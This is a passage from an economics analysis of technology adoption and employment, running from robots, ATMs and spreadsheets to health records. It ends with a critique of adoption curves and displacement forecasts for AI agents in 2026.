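The 81% is fragile because it depends heavily on Japan and Sweden, which had both high wages and many robots, while the other five countries had similar wages and few robots. American robots with servo control, which adjusts each movement by feedback, cost an average of $77,000 in 1984, while advanced robots sold in Japan cost $48,200. Relative to wages, the American robots were about 19% more expensive. That difference explains a gap of less than twofold under Tani's price equation, but the actual gap was more than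 sevenfold.

International rankings still usually compare robots per manufacturing worker, as ITIF's *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021) notes. This makes a low-wage country look backward for not buying robots that wouldn't save it money. It would be fairer to compare the number of robots each country has with the number its wages justify, but that second number depends heavily on a few countries and an exchange rate, as the American case shows.

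The recent growth in China's robot stock shows another limit of wage comparisons. According to JARA, it grew from 256,463 robots in 2015 to 2,027,190 in 2024, nearly eightfold, while Japan's grew by 57%. A threshold model can explain why a country with lower wages would adopt later, once robots had become cheap enough. But a growing manufacturing sector would also need more robots, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

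### What firms demanded from a robot

Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, looked for the reasons in data from 100 major American firms and 75 Japanese ones. In the average American industry, it took about 12 years from the first use of robots for half of the major potential users to start using them. In Japan it took about eight. Numerically controlled machine tools, an earlier technology, had reached that point in only about five years in the United States.

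Mansfield attributed the faster spread of robots in Japan entirely to its later start, which let Japanese firms learn from earlier users in the United States and elsewhere. Individual American industries took anywhere from one to 20 years, and a forecaster who used the 12-year average for each industry would have been wrong about most of them.

The larger difference was in how many robots each firm bought after it began using them. In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per employee as the American ones. Mansfield traced much of this gap to the return that firms required. Japanese companies often invested in robots that returned 20% a year, while American companies frequently insisted on 30% or more. The Japanese data suggested that American requirements would have cut robot use in Japan by at least half.

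In a cost-parity model, a higher required return acts like a higher price. Suppose a robot saves $20,000 a year and lasts a long time. A firm that wants a 20% return will pay up to $100,000 for it, and a firm that wants 30% will pay up to $67,000, so raising the required return from 20% to 30% has the same effect as raising the price by 50%. Tani's price equation implies that such an increase would cut robots per worker by about three quarters, while the response that Adachi and colleagues estimated implies a cut of about 46%. Mansfield's "at least half" is consistent with the first figure but slightly above the second.

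Two firms with the same wages, work and robot can therefore reach parity years apart. Forecasters can look up wages and prices, but they rarely know what return each firm requires. Mansfield notes that American firms may have exaggerated their cost of capital, or that capital may really have cost them more. Adoption is delayed by the same amount whether or not their caution was justified.

### Robots and jobs

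Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots increased employment in Japanese industries. They attribute this to higher production: robots lowered costs, so manufacturers cut prices and sold more, and the extra output needed more workers than the robots had replaced. The result held when they left out the car and electronics industries, whose own demand might have affected robot prices, and when they used robot export prices instead.

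They also compared local labour markets. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2% in Japan. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the same increase lowered employment by 1.6% in the United States. Per thousand workers, that is 22 more jobs for each added robot in Japan and 16 fewer in the United States. Tani estimated that a robot did the work of about two people, so direct replacement can't account for either number. Most of the effect must come from firms growing or shrinking, and from changes in the businesses around them.

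Differences in method don't fully explain the conflict. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) followed Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach with Japanese data and found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, but a positive one in manufacturing. This result is weaker than the later Japanese one, but it still doesn't show job losses. An article for RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, notes that Japan adopted robots very early and made its own, so its experience may not apply to other countries.

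Adachi and colleagues also summarise research from elsewhere. In Germany, robots reduced employment in manufacturing and increased it in services. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, robots raised productivity and wages. A study of German factories alone would have found displacement, even if a study of the whole German economy found little.

Some workers lose out even where total employment does not fall. Adachi found that between 1990 and 2007, robots held back wages in American production and material-moving jobs, which were mostly in the middle of the pay range. As a result, robots raised the ratio of high to middle wages by 6.4%.

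Employment practices also affected who lost work. Kusuda contrasts American unions, which represented particular trades such as welding, with Japanese unions, which represented everyone at a company. A welding robot threatened the American welder's job, so the union fought it. Large Japanese employers offered lifetime employment, and a welder there could move to running the robot and checking its work. Kusuda credits this with making Japanese workers welcome robots. If that is right, lifetime employment was one reason Japan deployed so many.

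## Bank machines and office software: adoption without a matching loss of jobs

In 2007, American banks had 415,000 cash machines, more than 20 times as many as in 1980, and were still adding tellers. The number of tellers has since fallen by about 44%, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. A forecaster who compared the cost of a teller with the cost of a machine could have predicted that banks would buy the machines, but not how many tellers they would employ afterwards.

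### Which banks bought cash machines first

A transaction at an automated teller machine (ATM) cost between a fifth and a little under half as much as one with a teller, according to two sources. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* (1999) puts the cost at 40 cents at a machine and between 90 cents and $2 at the counter. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, gives 27 cents and $1.07.

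Banks saved less than these figures imply because customers changed their habits. Someone who has to queue for a teller tends to do several things in one visit, but people with a machine nearby often withdraw small sums. By the Boston Fed's figures, the saving disappears when customers make somewhere between 2.25 and five machine transactions for each one they used to make at the counter.

Customers also took time to trust the machines, which first appeared in the United States in 1968. Citibank spent $50 million on them in 1977, but Oks cites a newspaper report from that year about a branch in Queens where most customers preferred to wait for a teller.

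An ATM costs about the same to install at a small bank as at a large one, so a threshold model predicts that large banks will buy first. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, tested this by estimating how likely a bank without ATMs was to adopt them in the next period. Larger banks were more likely to adopt, and so were banks in local markets where a few firms held most of the business. Regulation also affected adoption.

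*Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another study of ATM adoption, found that banks were more likely to adopt in urban, high-wage markets with fast-growing deposits, as a comparison of machine costs and wages would predict. It also found that a bank was more likely to adopt when more of its local competitors had already done so. This could be contagion, since banks could watch their neighbours' machines work, but a bank might equally have bought ATMs because it was losing customers to a rival that had them.

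Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, found a benefit that a comparison of labour costs leaves out. A bank card is more useful if it works in more places, so a bank with 50 branches could offer its customers more by installing machines than a bank with the same deposits and a single branch. They studied adoptions between 1972 and 1979, using branches as a measure of locations and deposits as a measure of customers. They found that banks with more of either adopted earlier, and that branches had the larger effect. Two banks with the same wages and the same number of withdrawals could therefore have quite different break-even points.

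Some ATMs didn't replace a teller. According to Oks, the law did not treat an ATM as a branch, so a bank could install one in a state where it wasn't allowed to open a branch. The Boston Fed describes some banks that offered a few machines for customers who needed cash outside opening hours, and others that installed several in each branch to take over work from tellers. Chase Manhattan averaged more than two machines per branch, while Bank One averaged five outside its branches for every branch it had. A forecaster could not have worked out how much labour ATMs saved from the number of machines alone.

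### Tellers by decade

No single survey covers the whole period. The figures for 1972 and 1980 come from a household survey used in Leon (1982), *Occupational winners and losers*. Those for 1985 and 1995 come from Cooke (1997), *Structural Change in the U.S. Banking Industry*, a report for the Department of Commerce. Later figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the May 2020 release. The latest figure, for 2025, is from the Bureau's *Tellers*. The counts of machines and branches are from the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007*.

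| Year | ATMs | Bank branches | Tellers | Source of teller figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | | | 288,000 | Household survey |
| 1980 | 19,000 | 39,000 | 531,000 | Household survey |
| 1985 | 61,000 | 44,000 | 484,000 | Department of Commerce |
| 1995 | 123,000 | 57,000 | 443,000 | Department of Commerce |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 67,000 | 526,750 | Employer survey |
| 2007 | 415,000 | 79,000 | 607,960 | Employer survey |
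| 2020 | | | 423,570 | Employer survey |
| 2025 | | | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Changes measured within one source are more reliable than those measured across sources. For example, the rise from 443,000 to 526,750 may partly reflect the switch to a different survey.

Teller employment grew fastest before most ATMs were installed. It rose 84% between 1972 and 1980, and in 1980 the country had only 19,000 ATMs. Oks quotes US Vice President J. D. Vance's claim that there are more tellers today than when the ATM was created, and calls it wrong. There are far fewer tellers now than in 2007, but the claim seems to hold against 1972, with 339,200 tellers now and 288,000 then. However, the increase happened before ATMs were common, so it isn't evidence about their effect on teller jobs.

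The number of tellers fell by 8% between 1985 and 1995, while the number of ATMs doubled and the number of bank branches rose by 30%. ATMs may not have been the only cause of the decline. Morisi (1996), writing in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, attributed falling bank employment to bank failures and mergers, and thought ATMs might have contributed as well.

Dividing the number of tellers by the number of branches gives about 11 tellers per branch in 1985, 7.8 in 1995 and 7.7 in 2007. These figures are rough because they mix surveys, but they suggest that the number of tellers per branch stopped falling in the mid-1990s, even though banks installed almost 300,000 more machines after that. Many of those machines were probably in shops and petrol stations, where there had never been a teller to replace. From 2002 to 2007, the number of tellers grew by 15% and the number of branches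 by 18%.

### Did cash machines create teller jobs?

The economist James Bessen gives the best-known explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015). ATMs reduced the number of tellers needed to run a branch in an average urban market from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services, which made them more valuable to the bank.

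The average teller earned $20,750 in 2002, so employing seven fewer tellers saved a branch about $145,000 a year, not counting benefits or the cost of the machines.

However, Bessen's own figures imply a small loss of jobs. If each branch has 35% fewer tellers and there are 43% more branches, total teller employment falls by about 7%, so the new branches offset most of the labour that the machines saved but not all of it. Banks would have needed 54% more urban branches to keep the same number of tellers. The Federal Reserve's national count of branches grew by about 51% over the same years, which would have been almost enough if branches everywhere had cut staff by the same proportion.

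It is also unclear how many of the new branches opened because of ATMs. States and the federal government were removing limits on branching at the same time, most notably with a 1994 law that allowed banks to operate across state lines. Mergers may have added branches too, since a small bank's head office can become a branch of the bank that buys it. Cooke reports that the number of banks fell by about 4,000 between 1980 and 1994, while the number of branches rose by about 14,000 on the count she used. If every bank that disappeared became one new branch, mergers would explain up to 29% of the increase.

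Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, describe nearly half a century of branch growth before the recent decline. Much of that growth came before ATMs were widespread. Bessen's mechanism probably accounts for some of the branches that opened after 1988, but nobody can tell from these totals what banks would have done without the machines. When ATMs were new, banks expected to need fewer branches, according to Cooke.

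### The technology that replaced the branch

Teller employment fell by 30% between 2007 and 2020, and by 2025 it was 44% below its 2007 level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further 13% fall by 2035. Oks attributes the decline to the iPhone, and specifically to mobile banking apps. Customers who could check a balance, pay a bill and deposit a cheque by phone had little reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches.

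The dates fit reasonably well. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which leaves out part-time tellers, shows 342,000 full-time tellers in 2007 and 332,000 in 2010, so the financial crisis made little difference. The number then fell to 235,000 in 2016 and 163,000 in 2023, before rising to 183,000 in 2025. The largest one-year fall was 52,000, between 2020 and 2021, so the pandemic probably sped up the change.

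Branch closures account for only part of the loss of teller jobs. Adams and Sherlund found in *Where's the Branch?* that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. Over the same decade, the number of full-time tellers fell by 39%, from 284,000 to 173,000. If the remaining branches had kept their staffing levels, closures would have removed about 54,000 jobs, roughly half of the 111,000 lost. The rest were lost at branches that stayed open. Apps may explain many of these losses too, because branches with fewer visitors need fewer tellers. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects staffing to fall because of more capable ATMs and video kiosks, which let one teller serve customers at several sites, so Oks's contrast between the harmless ATM and the job-destroying phone is a little too simple.

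A forecast based on cost comparisons would have put the decline much too early. The Boston Fed estimated in 1999 that an online transaction cost about 5 cents, an eighth of the cost at an ATM and at most an eighteenth of the cost at the counter. Banks had tried home banking in the 1980s, but many of those products failed because customers weren't interested. Cooke reports that by 1997 banks expected electronic banking to let them close branches. Instead, they added 18,000 over the next ten years. The number of branches did eventually fall, but the decline started more than a decade after online transactions had become far cheaper than tellers.

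A forecaster who compared tellers only with ATMs would have missed the decline in teller jobs for a different reason. Banking apps competed with branches and removed much of the need for a teller or a machine to hand over cash at a counter. Invoice clerks could lose work in the same way. If suppliers' and buyers' software exchanged orders and bills in a common format, there would be far fewer mismatches for either a clerk or an AI agent to resolve. Estimating when the agent becomes cheaper than the clerk wouldn't reveal this drop in work.

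Employment can also fall substantially without mass layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year over the next decade, all to replace people who leave, while total employment shrinks by about 4,500 a year. That implies roughly 31,000 tellers leave the occupation each year, about a tenth of the total. A bank can shrink its staff at the projected rate by not replacing one in seven of those who leave, so forecasters who look for layoffs as evidence of displacement would miss nearly all of it.

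### Spreadsheets, clerks and accountants

A spreadsheet recalculates a whole table when someone changes one number. Before VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, a clerk might have spent hours redoing the sums by hand. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. The usual explanation is that once calculation was cheap, managers asked for much more of it, and hired accountants and analysts to work out what would happen if, say, sales fell by a tenth or interest rates rose.

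Leon's figures for the years just before the spreadsheet make half of this story more convincing and the other half less so.

| Occupation | 1972 | 1980 | Change, 1972–80 | Change since 1980, per *Planet Money* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 1,584,000 | 1,904,000 | +20% | About −400,000 |
| Accountants | 714,000 | 1,047,000 | +47% | About +600,000 |

The number of bookkeepers grew slightly faster than total employment in the 1970s, then fell by roughly a fifth over the next 35 years. We would expect a reversal this clear if software took over their work. Payroll and accounting programs did at least as much of that work as spreadsheets did.

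The number of accountants, on the other hand, was already growing quickly without spreadsheets. It rose by almost 5% a year between 1972 and 1980, which Leon attributes to businesses and individuals becoming more aware of the need for financial management. An extra 600,000 by 2015 works out at only about 1.3% a year, not much faster than American employment as a whole. The comparison is loose because the definitions of both occupations changed, but it gives no sign that spreadsheets sped up the hiring of accountants. Spreadsheets may have prevented a worse slowdown, but the totals can't show that either.

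The two changes add up to a net gain of 200,000 jobs, but that figure is misleading about what happened to the clerks. Few who lost bookkeeping jobs could simply become accountants, because accountants usually need a degree that bookkeepers don't. Bessen describes similar pairs elsewhere. Desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers, and automated phone systems replaced switchboard operators while companies hired more receptionists. In his view, the main harm came from schools and employers being slow to teach the new skills workers needed, which kept the typical worker's pay flat.

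A forecast for "finance staff" would therefore have missed both changes, while a forecast for bookkeepers alone would have made the software look more destructive to jobs than it was. Forecasters must choose an occupation before estimating displacement, and that choice can determine whether they find any.

### Software users who never appear in the sales figures

Spreadsheet adoption is also hard to measure from sales, because in the 1980s people could copy a program from a colleague's disk. Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software Piracy*, estimated how many people in the United Kingdom used spreadsheets and word processors without paying for them.

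They extended Bass's model of diffusion to include people who copy the software. Let *X* be the number of buyers, *Y* the number of pirates and *N* the number of potential users, which depends on how many people have a personal computer. Existing users of either kind persuade others to adopt, and a share *α* of the people they persuade buy the program while the rest copy it:

d*X*/d*t* = [*a* + *αb*(*X* + *Y*)/*N*](*N* − *X* − *Y*)

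d*Y*/d*t* = (1 − *α*)*b*[(*X* + *Y*)/*N*](*N* − *X* − *Y*)

As in Bass's model, *a* measures adoption without imitation and *b* measures the strength of imitation. Fitting the model to sales gave an estimate of six pirates for every buyer. The pirates led to more than 80% of new sales by showing the software to people who then bought it.

The 80% figure depends on the model's assumption that a pirate's example influences others as much as a buyer's. Under that assumption, if pirates make up six sevenths of users, they must account for roughly six sevenths, or 86%, of all imitation. Pirates might have had less influence than buyers, for instance if they were students whom purchasing managers ignored. Nobody observed the pirates directly either, so the estimate of their number depends on the model being right about how software spreads.

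Even if the true ratio was three to one, a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to sales would have put the ceiling at a quarter of actual use. Anyone who compared sales with employment would also have credited each copy sold with the effect of four copies. Sales figures were a better guide to the number of bank machines, but not to what tellers did, as Bank One's network shows.

### When a subsidy sets the pace

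Price trends can also be a poor guide to adoption when much of the benefit goes to someone other than the buyer. Electronic health records had been available to American hospitals for decades, but in 2008 only about 9% had even a basic system. One reason was that hospitals paid for the systems, while much of the benefit, such as fewer repeated tests, went to patients and insurers.

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to use electronic records and, starting in 2015, reduced Medicare payments to those that didn't. By 2015, about 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

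Records software was improving anyway, so some of this growth would have happened without the law. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared hospitals eligible for the act's payments with those that weren't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, annual growth in the share with electronic records rose from 3.2 percentage points before the payments began to 14.2 points afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore seem to have added about eight points a year. The two groups treat different patients and may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is very large.

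At the earlier rate of 3.2 percentage points a year, adoption would have taken about 23 years to rise from 9% to 84%, instead of seven. A threshold model can include the subsidy as a cut in the price the hospital pays, and the penalty as a rise in the cost of keeping paper. But a forecaster in 2008 who extrapolated software prices would have had no reason to expect either. Someone who saw only the adoption figures afterwards could easily have fitted a contagion curve to them and concluded that hospitals had been copying one another.

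The new systems also created work. Doctors had to enter much more information themselves, and many hired scribes to type for them during appointments.

### From adoption to jobs

Three things determine how adoption changes employment in an occupation: how many hours of work the technology saves, how much more of the product people buy when it gets cheaper, and how many new tasks it creates. Suppose adopters produce a share *D* of an industry's output. The technology saves them a share *h* of the labour that each unit of output used to need, after allowing for review. If firms pass on all their savings to customers, then:

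jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − *Dh*) × [1 − *λDh*(1 − *m*)]^(−*ε*) + *Dn*

The first bracket is the labour still needed per unit of output. The second is the new price divided by the old one. It depends on *λ*, the share of the price that pays for this kind of labour, and on *m*, the machine's cost per dollar of labour it replaces. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The last term adds new jobs, where *n* is the number of new jobs at full adoption divided by the original number of jobs.

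Suppose an industry employs 100 translators, whose pay makes up 80% of the price of a translation. AI agents save half of the translators' hours and cost a tenth as much as the labour they replace. At full adoption, the price falls by 36%. Managing the agents creates five new jobs.

If the customers are companies that leave most of their manuals untranslated, demand might be very sensitive to price. With an elasticity of 2, the number of pages rises to 2.44 times the old number. Each page needs half the labour, so the industry needs 122 translators, and the five new jobs bring total employment up to 127. If the customers are courts that have to translate a fixed set of documents, the elasticity might be 0.5. The number of pages rises by only 25%, and employment falls to about 68.

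| Share of output from adopters | Jobs if demand is sensitive (*ε* = 2) | Jobs if demand is insensitive (*ε* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 107 | 93 |
| 50% | 114 | 85 |
| 100% | 127 | 68 |

The technology, its cost and the speed of adoption are the same in both columns. In this example, employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.4, or about 1.55 without the new jobs. Even with complete information about the agents, a forecaster couldn't say whether translators would gain or lose jobs without knowing how much customer demand responds to price.

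The more labour a technology saves, the more sales must grow to keep employment constant without new tasks. Sales must rise by 54% if it saves 35% of the labour, as in Bessen's urban branches, and double if it saves half. In Bessen's most extreme case, weaving, power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, so output had to grow 50-fold before the number of weavers could rise. Output did grow that much, because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. Such growth is less likely for a product people already buy as much of as they want.

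Labour's share of the price matters just as much. If translators' pay made up only 10% of the price, the same automation would lower the price by 4.5%, and employment would fall to about 60 even with an elasticity of 2. Many office jobs are like this. The clerks who process a supermarket's invoices account for a tiny share of the price of groceries, so automating their work won't noticeably increase food sales. The supermarket might use cheaper invoice processing to check bills more thoroughly, which would also increase demand for the work, but shoppers' response to grocery prices would have almost no effect on that demand.

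Firms may also keep the savings as profit, especially if they have few competitors. If the translation agencies did this, the price wouldn't fall, sales wouldn't grow, and employment would drop to 55 whatever the elasticity. This could matter for tellers too. Hannan and McDowell found that banks in concentrated markets were more likely to buy ATMs, so the banks that adopted them fastest may have been under the least pressure to share their savings with customers.

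New tasks are the hardest part to forecast, because they often don't have a name yet and may not last. Computers created jobs for operators, who loaded tapes, started programs and watched for faults. Leon counted 196,000 operators of computers and related equipment in 1972 and 522,000 in 1980, a larger increase than for bookkeepers. Newer computers automated most of this work, and the occupation has almost disappeared.

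## Fitting the curve to AI agents

Forecasters in late 2026 have very little data on how many firms have deployed agents, though they have plenty on how many use AI. One recent forecast of agent adoption uses two growth rates. Adoption takes about 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at the rate estimated from survey data, but five years at the rate assumed for San Francisco. With everything else unchanged, most of the city's office occupations pass the forecast's risk threshold by 2027 at the faster rate, and none do at the slower one.

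### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the most representative survey. It divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups and questions 200,000 of them every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%.

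In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for that month and 24.6% for early October 2026. Later that October, an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

These changes affect the fitted curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the answers under either wording imply a logistic growth rate *k* of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, adoption takes nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who joined the two series as if there were no break would get a rate of 0.7 and estimate about six years.

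Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, uses payment data to measure AI adoption. Its index is the share of more than 85,000 American businesses that paid for an AI product in a given month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The index was 56.8% for October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Ramp's customers aren't typical of American firms, and *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) notes that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

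McKinsey's 2026 survey asked 1,719 respondents in 97 countries about their organisations, and 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia.

| Who answers or pays | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employers (Census) | AI use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
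| Ramp's business customers | A payment for an AI product that month | 56.8% |
| Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey's respondents | Regular AI use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey, revenue above $1 billion | Scaling AI agents | 40% |
| McKinsey, smaller organisations | Scaling AI agents | 22% |

Only the last two rows are about agents. The others would count a firm where one person uses a chatbot to tidy up emails.

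Firm size explains part of the variation in AI use. In the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. A threshold model would predict this gap. The rate is slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees, perhaps because a chatbot subscription needs almost no set-up.

The 56.8% share also counts every firm that uses AI equally, though some use far more than others. Kharazian reports that the median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, which would buy about eight minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's time. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median is $10,200. That top 1% accounts for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

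### How much of this use is agents

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. With a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate for large organisations is about 0.6, so adoption would take seven or eight years to go from 10% to 90%. The growth rate for smaller organisations is zero. One year's change is weak evidence, though, and respondents decide for themselves what "scaling" means.

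Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of how people use its Claude models, so it counts uses instead of firms. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of business use through the programming interface followed what Anthropic calls automation patterns, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. The share in the chat app was about half. The 77% figure far overstates agent use because it includes single-step jobs such as translating a paragraph.

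*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) looks for agents in the timing of AI use. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would have about a seventh (14.3%) of the week's use. On Ramp, Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

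The data support "start" better than "supervise". An engineer can set ten agents to work on Monday morning and read the results that afternoon. An invoice agent might run without human direction and still be idle on Sundays, because suppliers send few invoices then.

Even agents that run continuously could go unnoticed in the total. If only 3% of human-directed AI use happened on Sundays and round-the-clock agents accounted for 29% of all tokens, Sunday's share of tokens would still be 6.3%. The fall in Sunday's share is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that weekday use has been growing faster than any continuous work.

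Spending by department suggests where agents might be working. Kharazian reports that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms are deploying customer service chatbots. If so, many of these deployments are only a few months old, and 2026 employment figures will reflect little of their effect.

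### Does price drive use?

AI use has risen sharply as prices have fallen, but the lower prices may not explain the growth. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) calculates that a 1% price cut leads to 4.3% more use, based on Ramp data in which the price of a token fell 43% and the number of tokens rose 11.1-fold.

That estimate is almost certainly much too high because it attributes all the growth to price, although models also became more capable and more people learned to use them. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Spending rose 4.7-fold, so spending per token fell by 58%, and repeating the calculation with that number gives 2.8 instead of 4.3.

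A month with an unusually large price drop gives a rough way to separate the effect of price from the general trend. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Tunguz's figures imply that use grew about 22% a month while prices fell about 3.5% a month. In October 2026, according to Kharazian, prices fell 21% and AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, use grew by about 29%. Prices fell six times as fast as usual, but use grew only about seven percentage points more than usual. That implies roughly 0.25% more use for each 1% price cut. This estimate rests on a single month, and firms may need longer than that to respond.

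Anthropic's business customers show a similarly weak response to cost. In the September 2025 index, tasks that cost more per use were more common than cheaper ones. After Anthropic's researchers adjusted for the type of task, a 1% higher cost was associated with about 0.3% less use. They concluded that businesses care more about what a model can do than about its price. However, this compares different tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen if the price of one task changed.

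This doesn't refute cost-parity models, because buyers may respond strongly to total cost even if they respond little to the price of tokens. In the earlier worked example, computation was $13 of the $103 cost of an accepted result, so a 1% cut in its price lowered the total by about 0.13%. If use then rises by 0.3%, a 1% cut in the total cost would raise use by more than 2%.

Better models also lower the total cost in ways other than price, which makes the effect of price even harder to isolate. Tunguz points out that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025, and he takes this as evidence that demand is highly sensitive to price. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable than the model it replaced, so customers probably needed fewer retries and less review.

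### A forecast that depends on one growth rate

Ravish Gupta and Saket Kumar applied an S-curve directly to agents in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, published in April 2026. They give each of 236 occupations an Agentic Task Exposure score, which is the sum of a product calculated for each task in the occupation. They multiply the task's importance, how well AI can do it, how much of it an agent could complete without handing over to a person, and the level of adoption in the region. They call a score of 0.35 or more moderate risk and 0.65 or more high risk.

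The adoption level is the same for every task in a given region and year, so each occupation's score is a fixed number multiplied by the value of a logistic curve. The curve contains no prices or wages, so the model represents diffusion but not cost parity. The timing of its forecasts depends entirely on the curve's growth rate, midpoint and ceiling.

| Basis | Growth rate *k* | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
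|---|---|---|
| Share of Indeed job adverts that mention AI | 0.13 | 34 |
| Nine years of McKinsey adoption surveys | 0.25 | 18 |
| Assumed for New York | 0.48 | 9 |
| Assumed for Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | 7 |
| Assumed for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gartner's projection for business software | 2.1 | 2 |

Gupta and Kumar treat the McKinsey rate as a lower bound because it covers every kind of AI, and the Gartner rate as an upper bound. The bounds are so far apart that they hardly restrict the choice of rate. Gartner, a market research firm, projected that the share of business applications with a built-in agent would rise from under 5% to 40% in one year. A vendor can add an agent to a product long before customers use it regularly, so the Gartner rate isn't a rate of deployment. The curve through the McKinsey data also fits poorly, with an R² of 0.70.

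The paper's forecast depends heavily on the growth rate, *k*. In the Bay Area, the projected share of occupations at moderate risk or above in 2027 is 2.5% if *k* is 0.40, 70.8% at the paper's chosen value of 0.85, and 87.3% at 1.20.

The published forecast doesn't include a run with the McKinsey rate, but the result can be worked out from the published scores. The occupations with the highest scores, such as credit analysts, have a fixed part of about 0.51. If *k* is 0.25 and the midpoint and ceiling stay the same, Bay Area adoption in 2027 is 61% instead of 84%. The highest score that year is then about 0.31, and no occupation reaches the threshold. By 2030, roughly a third of occupations reach it, compared with 93% in the published forecast.

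Small changes in adoption have such large effects because most scores are close to the threshold of 0.35. Raising *k* from 0.40 to 1.20 increases adoption in 2027 only from 69% to 89%, but that pushes most occupations over the threshold. Gupta and Kumar's adjustment for remote work, which accounts for employers in slower regions, lowers Bay Area finance scores by 16.8%. That would reduce the average finance occupation's score from 0.40 to 0.33.

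The model's inputs also guarantee the forecast's more reassuring result, that no occupation reaches high risk by 2030. The fixed part of the top score is 0.51 and adoption is capped at 92%, so that score can never exceed 0.47, however long adoption continues.

The midpoint is doubtful too. Gupta and Kumar put it at spring 2024 for the Bay Area, which implies that adoption there had reached 62% by early 2025. They cite McKinsey's finding that 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025, and say this puts the midpoint one to two years earlier. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that holds only if *k* is between about 0.25 and 0.5. With *k* at 0.85, the midpoint would be only seven months earlier, near the end of 2024.

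The share of organisations that were scaling agents, 23%, is a better guide to deployment. At the same growth rate, that share would reach the curve's midpoint in late 2026.

Some of the occupation scores are also hard to believe. Judges tie with credit analysts for the highest score because the model identifies work that needs a person by searching task descriptions for words such as "negotiate" and "diagnose", and "sentence defendants" contains none of them. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge this and describe their scores as upper bounds. A broader set of search terms flagged 25% of tasks as needing a person, instead of 13.8%.

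They found no relationship between the scores and employment changes from 2023 to 2024 (correlation −0.04), which they attribute to the period being too early. For 2025, they found that employment in finance, legal and business support fell by 0.6% on average, while healthcare employment grew by 3.6%. In the Bay Area, administrative and business support employment fell 9.3% in a year, while healthcare employment rose.

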